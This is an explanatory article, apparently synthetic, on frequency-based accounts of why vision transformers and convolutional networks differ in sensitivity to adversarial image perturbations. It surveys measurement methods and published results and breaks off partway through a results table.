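# Frequency-based explanations of why vision transformers and convolutional networks differ in adversarial sensitivity

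## What is the frequency explanation, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "truck" or "ship". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and a person with access to the network can make it return the wrong label by changing the picture by an amount too small to notice, called an adversarial perturbation. Until about 2020, the strongest classifiers were convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across the image. Vision transformers (ViTs), which cut the image into patches and combine them using self-attention, then reached similar accuracy. When researchers attacked both kinds of network with very small perturbations, several groups found that the ViTs kept more of their accuracy.

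The frequency explanation is a proposed reason for that gap. Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness varies across an image, in cycles per image side. Broad shapes and shading have low frequencies; fine edges, texture and noise have high ones. The explanation is a chain of three claims:

1. ViTs use less of the high-frequency content of images than CNNs do.
2. The small perturbations that standard attacks produce are mostly high-frequency.
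3. ViTs therefore resist those attacks better, but stay exposed to low-frequency perturbations.

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) gave an early version of the frequency explanation in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) gives much the same explanation, based on tests with filtered images. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) sets out the reasoning step by step and argues that if the usual attacks mainly disturb high frequencies, comparisons that rely on them are biased against CNNs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a recent version in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, reporting that attacks damage CNNs through middle and high frequencies and ViTs through low and middle ones.

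Each link in the explanation can be false even if the others are true. The claim about what ViTs use might hold only for particular trained models. For instance, Shao and colleagues compared public models that had been tuned separately by their designers. The standard ViTs had learned from 14 million images before their final training, while most of the CNNs had not.

The claim about attacks is less certain than it seems, because an attack has no fixed frequency spectrum. Standard attacks follow the gradients of the network under attack, and *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) presents evidence that they adapt to whichever frequency band the network is sensitive to. An attack on a network that depends on low frequencies should therefore shift towards low frequencies. A ViT's preference for low frequencies would then help only if low-frequency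 content were also harder to disturb with a small change.

Finally, the conclusion could be wrong even if both premises are true. ViTs and CNNs may differ in both the frequencies they use and their robustness, but some other property may cause the difference in robustness.

### How the three kinds of network process an image

A colour image 224 pixels on a side, the usual input size for ImageNet, holds 150,528 numbers, one for each of the three colour channels at every pixel. ImageNet is a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

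The typical CNN in this literature is the ResNet, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Its first layer has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. Each filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights, adds up the results, moves two pixels along and repeats, using the same weights everywhere. This produces a 112-by-112 grid of responses. A pooling step shrinks the grid to 56 by 56, and further layers, whose spatial filters measure 3 by 3, reduce it to 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and finally 7 by 7. The network then averages over the grid and computes a score for each class. Each response in the early layers depends on only a small area of the picture, so the network combines information from opposite corners only after many layers.

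*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) described the ViT. The model splits a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector called a token. The network adds a learned code for the patch's position to each token. It also puts one extra token in front and uses that token's final state to classify the image. The "Base" model has twelve layers. In each layer, self-attention computes a weight for every pair of tokens from their contents and updates each token with a weighted sum over all of them. A small two-layer network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) then processes each token separately. Any patch can therefore affect any other from the first layer on, and the attention weights change from image to image.

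Dividing an image into patches does not necessarily blur it. A wave needs at least two samples per cycle, so a row of 14 tokens can carry at most seven cycles per image side as a pattern from token to token. Finer detail has to be stored within the token vectors. ViT-Base has room for it there, because its linear map takes in 768 numbers per patch and outputs 768.

*MLP-Mixer: An all-MLP Architecture for Vision* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) introduces a model that starts with the same 196 tokens but uses neither self-attention nor small sliding filters. The Mixer arranges the tokens in a table with 196 rows and, in the Base model, 768 columns. One MLP takes a column at a time and maps its 196 entries to 196 new ones, which mixes information between positions. A second MLP takes a row at a time and mixes information within a token. The position-mixing weights span the whole image,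 as self-attention does, but after training they are the same for every image. The Mixer can therefore be used to test whether patches and global reach are enough to produce ViT-like behaviour without attention.

### What an attack may change, and how researchers score it

The formal definition of an adversarial example follows *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). Let x be an image that the network classifies correctly, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A changed image x + δ is an adversarial example if the network gives it a different class, its pixel values still lie between 0 and 1, and the size of δ is at most a budget, epsilon (ε).

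Two measures of a perturbation's size are common. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L-infinity limit of ε lets every value change by up to ε. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squared changes, so an L2 limit allows large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. The same perturbation can have very different sizes under the two norms. For example, changing all 150,528 values by 0.001 gives an L-infinity size of 0.001 and an L2 size of about 0.39.

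Budgets also appear in different units across papers. Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and many authors state L-infinity budgets on that scale.

| ε on the 0–1 scale | In steps of 1/255 | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26/255 | Shao and colleagues, smallest budget on ImageNet |
| 0.01 | 2.55/255 | Shao and colleagues, largest budget in their main comparison |
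| 0.031 | 8/255 | Chen and colleagues, on small images |

The smallest of these, 0.001, is about a quarter of one brightness step. If the picture began as an ordinary 8-bit file, saving it again in that format would round the perturbation away. A ViT advantage at 0.001 is a real difference in how the network responds, but it falls far short of a defence against attacks.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual means of finding δ. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the case for it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. For an L-infinity budget each step is

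$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here L is the network's loss (its degree of error) on the correct label y, θ is the network's weights and α is the step size. The gradient gives the direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. Shao and colleagues ran 40 of these steps.

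Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that applying the sign function to the gradient turns some of its low-frequency information into high frequencies. Part of the high-frequency content of an L-infinity perturbation may therefore come from the attack's use of the sign function and not from the network.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed where this one did not. Croce and Hein found that PGD can fail because its step size is fixed and because the gradient of a common loss function nearly vanishes when the network is very confident. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines two self-adjusting versions of PGD with FAB, which also uses gradients, and Square Attack, which only queries the network.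 Shao and colleagues measured a ResNet-50's robust accuracy at ε = 0.001 as 28.2% under PGD and 13.2% under AutoAttack.

### Images as sums of waves

The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform rewrites an image of M by N pixels as a sum of M × N waves of different frequencies and directions. The coefficient of each wave is

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(m,n)\, e^{-2\pi i (um/M + vn/N)}$$

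where u and v count cycles down and across the image. Coefficients beyond the halfway point repeat the lower frequencies in the opposite direction, so a 224-pixel image holds at most 112 cycles per side along either axis.

A grey image of 4 by 4 pixels in which every row reads 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 has 16 frequency coefficients, of which three are nonzero. F(0,0) is the sum of all pixels, 9.6, which divided by 16 gives the average brightness of 0.6. F(0,1) and F(0,3) are both 1.6, and together they describe a wave that completes one cycle across the image and swings 0.2 above and below the average. Adding a perturbation that alternates between +0.01 and −0.01 along each row changes only F(0,2), from 0 to 0.16, because the perturbation is a pure wave of two cycles per side, the highest frequency that four pixels can hold.

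Each coefficient is a complex number. Its magnitude is the strength of the wave, and its phase is the position of the wave's crests. If the original pattern shifts one pixel to the right, each row becomes 0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, and F(0,1) becomes −1.6i. The magnitude is still 1.6, but the phase has changed by a quarter of a cycle. In a photograph, the phases largely determine where edges fall, and an attacker can alter phase and magnitude separately.

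Many papers use the discrete cosine transform instead, which avoids complex numbers. For a row of N pixels it is

$$D[k] = \lambda_k \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n \cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N}$$

with λ₀ = √(1/N) and λₖ = √(2/N) for the rest; for an image, one applies it along the rows and then along the columns. The row 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 gives 1.20, 0.18, 0.20 and −0.08. The alternating perturbation gives 0, 0.008, 0 and 0.018, with about 85% of its energy (the sum of squares) at the highest index. The picture is the same as before, only a little smeared, since these cosines do not line up exactly with the Fourier waves.

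To isolate a band, researchers multiply the coefficients by a mask of ones and zeros and transform the result back into pixels. A low-pass mask keeps the low frequencies and leaves a blurred picture, while a high-pass mask keeps the high frequencies and leaves outlines and grain. Masking a clean image tests frequency reliance, which is how much the network's accuracy depends on a band. Masking a perturbation tests frequency sensitivity, which is how much the network reacts to a disturbance in that band. Researchers don't agree on where to divide low from high frequencies. Chen and colleagues keep a circle around the lowest frequency, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) keep a square in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, and Maiya and colleagues divide 64 cosine frequencies roughly in half.

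Natural photographs hold most of their energy at low frequencies, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface and have similar brightness, while sharp edges take up little of the picture. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, cite the standard rule that a wave's power falls roughly with the square of its frequency, so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power. This gives some reason to expect high-frequency attacks. In the 4-by-4 example, adding a slow wave of height 0.01 would change the existing slow wave by only 5%, but adding a fast wave of the same height would create alternating detail where there was none.

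### The idea before vision transformers

Jo and Bengio asked why CNNs classify new images well but fail on adversarial examples. They suspected that the networks learned surface statistics, regularities of the pixels that training and test photographs share, instead of the objects. To test this, they filtered CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel images in ten classes, while keeping the objects recognisable. A 200-layer ResNet trained on ordinary images misclassified 5.2% of ordinary test images and 23.4% of images without frequencies above 11 cycles per side. The gap was largest, at 28 percentage points, when they trained on images missing a random tenth of the frequencies and tested on images without the high frequencies. The experiment showed that CNNs depend on the Fourier statistics of their training data. Jo and Bengio ran no attacks, so the link to adversarial examples remained a conjecture.

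Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) made the link to high frequencies explicit in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They split CIFAR-10 images at 12 cycles per side and showed eight cases in which a ResNet-18 correctly labelled the original and the faint high-frequency remainder, but mislabelled the low-frequency version, which looks almost unchanged to a person. They used such cases to argue for a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If a person gives the image and its low-frequency copy the same label and the network does not, the network must be wrong about one of them, so it cannot be both accurate and robust under any perturbation budget large enough to turn one into the other. The reasoning is sound, but that budget may be large because blurring can change a pixel near a strong edge by many times 8/255.

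Wang and colleagues also smoothed the first-layer filters of a trained CNN, because a filter whose neighbouring weights are similar passes little high-frequency content. Robust accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.03 rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while accuracy on clean images dropped from 85.6% to 63.1%. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training, reached 40.3% in the same test. Suppressing high frequencies in the first layer therefore improved robustness, but by much less than adversarial training did.

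Yin and colleagues added evidence that high frequencies carry usable information. They trained and tested networks on severely high-pass-filtered ImageNet pictures, and the networks exceeded 50% accuracy using features almost invisible to people. They also found that adversarial perturbations against normally trained networks tend towards high frequencies, although they mainly relied on a map of the errors networks make when a single wave is added to the image as noise, rather than on an attack.

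Maiya and colleagues then showed that much of this depended on the data. Under PGD, high frequencies most affected a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, as the earlier work implied. For normally trained networks on ImageNet and its reduced version TinyImageNet, low to middle frequencies mattered most, and low-frequency perturbations on these larger images could also escape human notice. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) still describes the findings on high- and low-frequency attacks as contradictory. Much of the early support for the high-frequency view came from CIFAR-10, whereas Shao and colleagues made their main comparison of ViTs and CNNs on ImageNet.

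## How is a network's sensitivity to each frequency measured?

Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet disagree partly because the images differ and partly because the tests do. Researchers use five main procedures to study how a network responds to frequency. Each measures something different, so the same network can appear insensitive to high frequencies in one test and sensitive to them in another.

| Procedure | What the researcher does | What it measures |
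|---|---|---|
| Filtered test images | Removes a band from clean images | Frequency reliance |
| Fourier heat map | Adds one wave of fixed size | Average sensitivity to that wave |
| Band noise | Adds random noise within a band | Average sensitivity to the band |
| Filtered or band-limited attack | Adds part of a finished attack, or runs a new attack inside the band | One band's part in a general attack, or worst-case sensitivity to the band |
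| Perturbation spectrum | Takes the Fourier transform of a finished attack | Where that attack puts its energy |

### Filtering the test images

The simplest procedure masks part of each clean test image's spectrum. With a mask m, the filtered image is

$$x_m = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(m \odot \mathcal{F}(x))$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and ⊙ multiplies each coefficient by its mask value. Researchers classify the filtered images at a series of cut-offs and plot the accuracy.

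In *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022) ran this test on ViT-B and two ResNets, all trained with the same data augmentation. ViT-B was the most accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, at 82.0%, compared with 79.8% for ResNet-50 and 81.6% for ResNet-101. It also did best on low-pass pictures, but worse than both ResNets on high-pass ones. This directly supports the claim that ViTs use less high-frequency content.

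Filtered pictures look unlike anything in the training data, so a network trained only on ordinary photographs may fail on a picture without shading even if the remaining detail is enough to identify the object. To measure how much this matters, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, tested a standard MobileNetV1, a small CNN, on filtered ImageNet pictures, then trained the same architecture from scratch on pictures with the same filtering. The standard network reaches about 73% accuracy on unfiltered pictures.

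| Frequencies kept (cycles per side) | Standard network | Network retrained on that band |
|---|---|---|
| 0–65 | 63.1% | 72.1% |
| 0–25 | 29.3% | 66.5% |
| 0–10 | 4.6% | 52.0% |
| 10 and above | 39.4% | 72.1% |
| 25 and above | 4.3% | 70.6% |
| 65 and above | 0.4% | 65.2% |
| 60–75 only | 0.2% | 58.7% |

The retrained network reaches 65.2% accuracy using only frequencies above 65 cycles, which the standard network's results alone would suggest are useless for recognition. Removing the frequencies below 10 cycles, which make up less than 1% of the coefficients, lowers the standard network's accuracy by almost half and the retrained network's by about one percentage point. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) reports a similar mismatch in the other direction, where training on high-pass CIFAR-10 images gave only about 15% accuracy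 on ordinary images, compared with 10% for guessing.

A filtering curve therefore reflects both how much the network uses a frequency band and how well it tolerates unfamiliar images. ViTs and CNNs might differ in either. Zhang and colleagues retrained only a CNN, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap that Bai and colleagues found comes from unfamiliar images.

### Adding one wave at a time

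Yin and colleagues left the image intact and added a single wave to it. Their Fourier heat map has one cell for each pair of frequencies (i, j), and to fill a cell they computed

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

for many test images. U is a wave of that frequency with an L2 norm of 1, v sets the size of the perturbation, and r is +1 or −1 at random. They treated each colour channel independently. The cell shows the network's error rate on the altered images. For ImageNet they set v to 15.7, and for CIFAR-10 to 4.

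In a 224-by-224-pixel image, one cell, for example, represents a wave with 28 cycles across the image and none down it. The squared values of U must add up to 1 over the 50,176 pixels, so U has an amplitude of √2/224, or about 0.0063. Multiplying by 15.7 gives 0.099. The wave repeats every eight pixels, and the changes along each row are +0.099, +0.070, 0, −0.070, −0.099, −0.070, 0 and +0.070, with the signs reversed if r is −1. In the Fourier transform, only F(0,28) and its mirror image F(0,196) change, each by about 2,487. If the network then mislabels 30,000 of the 50,000 validation images, the cell's value is 60%. Yin and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 mislabels about 24% of ordinary images, so in this example the wave would account for 36 percentage points and the network's ordinary errors for the rest.

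A height of 0.099 is about 25/255, roughly a hundred times the smallest budget in the early comparisons of ViTs and CNNs. A heat map at this norm shows the response to a visible pattern, and the frequencies may rank differently for tiny perturbations. A large norm can also hide differences. At a norm of 24, some waves cut ImageNet accuracy below 10%. At 40, the error rate is at least 95% over a large area around the lowest frequencies, which leaves little to compare.

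Yin and colleagues found that standard CNNs were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies at the norms of 4 and 15.7. However, their main ImageNet map covers only the central 63-by-63 square of the spectrum, so it stops at 31 cycles per image side, out of a possible 112.

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, had already used single waves as attacks, and they had a theoretical reason to expect them to work on CNNs. Convolving an image x with a filter h multiplies each Fourier coefficient by a number that depends only on the filter:

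$$\mathcal{F}(h * x) = \mathcal{F}(h) \odot \mathcal{F}(x)$$

This holds exactly if the image wraps around at its edges. A stack of such layers without activation functions turns each wave into the same wave, stronger or weaker. The perturbation that disturbs the output most for its length is then a single wave, with some weighting across the colour channels. Strides and average pooling mix a few waves, and the result no longer holds once activation functions are added, so the theory is only a guide for real networks.

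Tsuzuku and Sato tested this sensitivity by finding the wave that changed the most predictions and adding it to every image. The search needs only the network's predicted labels. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity limit of 10/255, the best wave changed 51% to 82% of predictions across four CNNs, while random noise under the same limit changed 5% to 8%. On ImageNet, a single wave used for all images and all four networks changed 35% to 50% of predictions at 10/255 and 62% to 76% at 20/255. But on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack changed fewer than 1% of predictions for three of the four networks.

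On ImageNet, middle-frequency waves did the most damage, and the networks were relatively robust to high-frequency ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yin and colleagues' finding, because a map that ends at 31 cycles leaves out most of the high frequencies. The two papers' maps are easy to misread side by side, because Tsuzuku and Sato put the highest frequencies at the centre and Yin and colleagues put the lowest there.

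Tsuzuku and Sato also tested a plain network of fully connected layers, which in most cases had no comparable weak spots. They took this as evidence that convolution causes the sensitivity. But they tested this network only on small images, and it differs from a CNN in many ways besides convolution. Its design also differs from the MLP-Mixer's.

### Heat maps of vision transformers

Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, made heat maps of a ViT beside two CNNs, using 1,000 ImageNet validation images. One CNN was a ResNet-50. The other was BiT (Big Transfer), an enlarged ResNet whose designers pre-trained it on the same larger image collection as the ViT. The ResNet-50 lost accuracy at high frequencies, while ViT and BiT withstood most waves. Paul and Chen summarised each map by percentiles of its cells:

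| Error rate at | ResNet-50 | BiT (m-r101x3) | ViT (L-16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 21.8% | 13.9% | 6.7% |
| Median | 40.4% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| 95th percentile | 63.6% | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The median falls by 33 points from ResNet-50 to ViT, but it also falls by 24 points from ResNet-50 to BiT, which has no self-attention. Paul and Chen suggested that BiT and ViT might have low sensitivity because they are wider and were pre-trained on a larger dataset. Someone comparing only ResNet-50 and ViT would have attributed the whole difference to architecture.

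The remaining gap between BiT and ViT is hard to interpret. In another of Paul and Chen's experiments, the same ViT misclassified 17% of 1,000 unaltered validation images. Strangely, its error rate is below 8% in half the cells of a map made by adding noise. The experiments may have used different images or preprocessing, but randomly choosing 1,000 images is unlikely to produce so large a difference. Paul and Chen also give no norm for their waves, so readers cannot compare their values directly with those in Yin and colleagues' maps.

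Bai and colleagues later made a heat map of ViT-B with Yin and colleagues' settings, a norm of 15.7 and the whole ImageNet validation set. They found the network highly sensitive to high-frequency waves. They included no CNN map for comparison, so the result does not show which architecture is more sensitive. The same paper found that ViT-B used high frequencies less than ResNets did, so a network can evidently rely little on a band and still be highly sensitive to noise in it. Their ViT-B was smaller than Paul and Chen's model and, unlike theirs, was trained on ImageNet alone.

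### Adding random noise within a band

A single wave is an unusual disturbance. To test a whole band, researchers generate random noise z, keep the part inside the band B and scale it to a fixed norm v:

$$n_B = v\,\frac{\mathcal{F}^{-1}(m_B \odot \mathcal{F}(z))}{\lVert \mathcal{F}^{-1}(m_B \odot \mathcal{F}(z)) \rVert}$$

Yin and colleagues added noise with a norm of 8 to CIFAR-10 images, limiting it to a frequency band that they widened step by step from either the lowest or the highest frequency. *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (2022) uses band noise to compare ViTs with CNNs.

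Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, borrowed a more refined method from the study of human vision. They converted ImageNet pictures to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 20% of the original, so that added noise wouldn't push pixels past black or white. They added noise in seven frequency bands, each one octave wide (the upper limit is twice the lower). For each band, they found the noise strength at which accuracy on a 16-class task fell to 50%, then fitted a bell curve to the results. The curve gives the frequency of greatest sensitivity, the width of the sensitive range and the height of the peak.

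Subramanian and colleagues tested 14 people and 76 networks, including CNNs and ViTs. People were sensitive to a range of frequencies about one octave wide, and the networks' range was two to four times as wide. Noise at frequencies that hardly affect a person can therefore impair a network. The analysis pooled the architectures, so these figures don't show how ViTs differ from CNNs. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related test to models that process both text and images. When pixel error was equal across bands, accuracy fell most in the bands where the models had been most sensitive to patterns in a separate test.

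A network's resistance to random noise in a frequency band is a poor guide to its resistance to an attack in the same band. For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by roughly g · δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Let g_B be the part of the gradient inside the band, and d the number of waves in the band. An attacker can raise the loss by about v‖g_B‖ with a perturbation of L2 norm v along g_B. Random noise of the same norm in the band is mostly perpendicular to g_B, so it typically changes the loss by only about v‖g_B‖/√d. The band from 75 to 90 cycles per side contains about 7,800 waves in each colour channel, so an attack there would be nearly 90 times as effective as noise in a single channel, and the factor is larger across all three. The factor also depends on the width of the band, so ranking bands by sensitivity to noise can give a different order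 from ranking them by sensitivity to attacks.

### Filtered attacks and band-limited attacks

There are two ways to attack a single band. In a filtered attack, the researcher runs an ordinary attack to the end, then removes the other frequencies from the perturbation:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta), \qquad \text{test } x + \mathcal{F}^{-1}(m_B \odot \mathcal{F}(\delta^*))$$

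In a band-limited attack, the search itself stays inside the band:

$$\delta_B^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon,\ \delta \in B} L(x+\delta), \qquad \text{test } x + \delta_B^*$$

Only the band-limited attack estimates the most damage that a perturbation in the band can do. For example, suppose an image has one low-frequency and one high-frequency direction, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 1. The loss gradient in the low-frequency direction is 3 for both network A and network B, but in the high-frequency direction it is 4 for A and 0.5 for B. The best unrestricted perturbation is (0.6, 0.8) for A and about (0.99, 0.16) for B. Keeping only the low-frequency part raises the loss by 1.8 for A and 2.96 for B. A band-limited attack uses the whole budget in the low-frequency direction and raises the loss by 3 for both.

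The two networks are equally vulnerable to low frequencies, but the filtered attack makes B look much more vulnerable because the attacker used less of the budget on low frequencies when attacking A. The same distortion could arise between a CNN that is sensitive to high frequencies and a ViT that is not, so it could affect any claim that ViTs are weaker at low frequencies. Shao, Shi and colleagues used filtered attacks for their early comparison.

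In another variant, Chen and colleagues applied a low-pass filter to the whole attacked image. Raising the cut-off restores both useful detail and the strength of the perturbation, so the accuracy of standard CNNs on CIFAR-10 rose to around 40% and then fell to zero. To control for the lost detail, they compared each curve with one for clean images filtered in the same way. At low frequencies, the gap between the curves began near zero for CNNs and at 10 to 20 percentage points for ViTs. But each perturbation came from an unrestricted attack on the network under test, so the low-frequency gap may partly reflect how the attack distributed the perturbation across frequencies.

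Zhang and colleagues built a band-limited version of PGD. At every step they transform the gradient, set the coefficients outside the band to zero, transform back and take the usual signed step. The sign function moves some energy back outside the band. For example, it turns a sine wave of 5 cycles per side into a square wave, with only about 81% of its energy at 5 cycles, 9% at 15 and most of the rest at higher frequencies. Clipping to the budget has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore also made a version without the sign function or clipping. It adds the filtered gradient itself, scaled so that the average change per pixel is fixed at each step. This version stays in the band but does not strictly limit how far any one pixel can move.

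They used the signed version to attack the standard MobileNetV1 from the filtering test. Its accuracy fell from about 73% to 17.5% when the attack was limited to frequencies between 0 and 15 cycles, to 4.8% between 15 and 30, and to 3.0% between 75 and 90, even though the network's accuracy was only 0.2% when it saw the 75–90 band alone. Attacks on higher bands are more effective partly because those bands contain more waves. A ring from 75 to 90 cycles contains eleven times as many as a disc of radius 15, so the attacker has many more directions to choose from.

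The network that Zhang and colleagues trained only on frequencies up to 65 cycles is a more extreme case. When they attacked it through frequencies above 65 cycles, its accuracy still fell from 72.1% to 1.7%. Some of the damage may come from energy that leaked back below 65 cycles, but the result fits the pattern in Bai and colleagues' ViT-B. Training a network without high frequencies does not make it ignore them, so even firm evidence that ViTs rely less on fine detail would not establish that they resist high-frequency attacks.

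Yin and colleagues expected an attacker to easily defeat defences that compress the image to remove high frequencies by searching the low frequencies instead, because the standard CNN was sensitive across almost the whole spectrum. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) similarly reports that PGD at 8/255 was highly effective against vision-language models in all three frequency settings tested.

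### The spectrum of a finished attack

Researchers can also attack the network with a perturbation without restricting its frequencies, then take the perturbation's Fourier transform. Yin and colleagues did this with PGD and averaged the magnitude of each coefficient over the successful attacks. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, the spectrum was nearly flat. They described the perturbations as more concentrated in high frequencies than natural images, whose energy is mostly at low frequencies. Both descriptions are correct, and much of the argument over whether attacks are "high-frequency" depends on which comparison an author makes. Yin and colleagues also warned that these spectra depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation.

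Krishnamachari and colleagues removed part of that dependence by examining the gradient that attacks follow. They proved that the Fourier transform of the gradient, with the right scaling, is the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients. Their measure of sensitivity at radius k is the share of the gradient's power at that distance from zero frequency:

$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{\rho(u,v)=k} |\mathcal{F}(\nabla_x L)(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{\rho(u,v)\ge 1} |\mathcal{F}(\nabla_x L)(u,v)|^2}$$

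where ρ(u,v) is the distance, rounded to a whole number. PGD perturbations had spectra that closely resembled these profiles. Among public ImageNet models, a ViT was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, whereas BiT and a ResNet-18 responded across the spectrum and less at the high end. This is the reverse of what the frequency explanation predicts, though the models' training differed as well as their architectures.

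The measure has two limits. Because the shares add up to 1, making a network's gradient ten times larger at every frequency does not change its profile, so the profile cannot show which network is more robust. And because a ring at radius 60 holds about six times as many waves as one at radius 10, higher-frequency rings get larger shares even when the gradient is equally strong for every wave. This effect is the same for every architecture, so it does not explain why the ViT's profile differed from those of the CNNs.

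A result from Paul and Chen also runs against the frequency explanation. They used DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and applied the cosine transform to its perturbations. The energy spread over almost the whole spectrum for the ViT and gathered at low frequencies for ResNet-50 and BiT. They concluded that an attacker must disturb nearly all frequencies to fool a ViT. The spectrum does not establish this, because it shows only where one attack put its energy, and a band-limited attack might have succeeded with far fewer frequencies.

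### What counts as high, and what counts as equal

Two papers that use the same procedure may still test different frequency bands. Some researchers use circular filters and others use square ones, and they also define the cut-off differently. Zhang and colleagues give a radius, while Chen and colleagues give a diameter. A square of width 30 holds about 27% more coefficients than a circle of diameter 30, and it reaches 21 cycles along the diagonal instead of 15. The formula in Bai and colleagues' paper gives a cross, because it keeps a coefficient if the smaller of its horizontal and vertical distances from the centre is below the limit. Fine vertical stripes would then pass through every low-pass filter, and the high-pass filter would keep only patterns that are fine in both directions. The formula may be a misprint that should use the larger distance, which would give a square.

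Image size also affects the measurement. A 32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture can hold at most 16 cycles per side. If it is enlarged to 224 pixels to suit a standard ViT, its finest detail still has 16 cycles but now falls in the lowest seventh of the available range. Chen and colleagues caution that, for this reason, their curves may peak at different frequencies on different datasets.

For a ViT, the patch size adds another boundary. A 14-by-14 grid of tokens can represent variation between tokens only up to seven cycles per side. This limit falls to three cycles with 32-pixel patches and rises to twelve with 16-pixel patches on a 384-pixel image. A fixed frequency cut-off can therefore separate different parts of the computation in two ViTs with different token grids.

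Heat-map and band-noise tests usually add the same pixel norm at every frequency. This is a larger relative change at high frequencies, where natural images have less energy. If image power falls with the square of frequency, as is usually assumed, then a wave added at 56 cycles is 28 times larger relative to the image's own amplitude at that frequency than an equal wave added at 2 cycles. Equal norms are appropriate for studying attacks, because an attacker's budget limits the absolute change in pixels. They are less suitable for showing that a network relies more on one band, because any system that responded to relative change would look more sensitive to high frequencies.

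Two disturbances can also affect a network differently even when their strengths match at every frequency. Yin and colleagues designed random noise with the same average strength as artificial fog at each frequency, and trained a CIFAR-10 network on images containing it. The network became more robust to single low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on images with the heaviest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for a network trained without the noise.

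## What did the first frequency-filtered attacks on transformers find?

Shao and colleagues brought filtered attacks into the comparison of ViTs and CNNs with *On the Adversarial Robustness of Visual Transformers*. They published the first version in 2021, about five months after the ViT appeared, and revised it until 2022. They ran PGD against public models on 1,000 ImageNet images. They then divided the finished perturbations by frequency to find out why the ViTs generally kept more of their accuracy.

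They filtered each perturbation with a mask M, using the cosine transform (DCT) and its inverse (IDCT), and added what was left to the clean image:

$$x_{\text{test}} = x + \mathrm{IDCT}\big(M \odot \mathrm{DCT}(x_{\text{adv}} - x)\big)$$

A 224-pixel image has 224 × 224 cosine coefficients in each colour channel. The low-pass mask keeps the perturbation's coefficients in the 32 × 32 block at the low-frequency corner, the high-pass mask keeps those in the 192 × 192 block at the opposite corner, and a "full-pass" setting keeps them all. The cosine with index k completes k/2 cycles across the image, so the two blocks meet at 16 cycles per side. The image itself keeps all its frequencies, so the experiment measures frequency sensitivity and not frequency reliance.

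### The results for high and low frequencies

The clearest contrast is between ViT-B/16 and a CNN that Shao and colleagues list as "ResNet50-32x4d". Its accuracy and 25 million parameters match PyTorch's `torchvision.models.resnext50_32x4d`, so it is a ResNeXt-50, a ResNet variant that divides some of its convolutions into 32 parallel groups.

| Part of the perturbation kept | Budget ε | ViT-B/16 | ResNeXt-50 |
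|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary images) | – | 75.7% | 77.6% |
| High frequencies | 0.001 | 66.3% | 47.7% |
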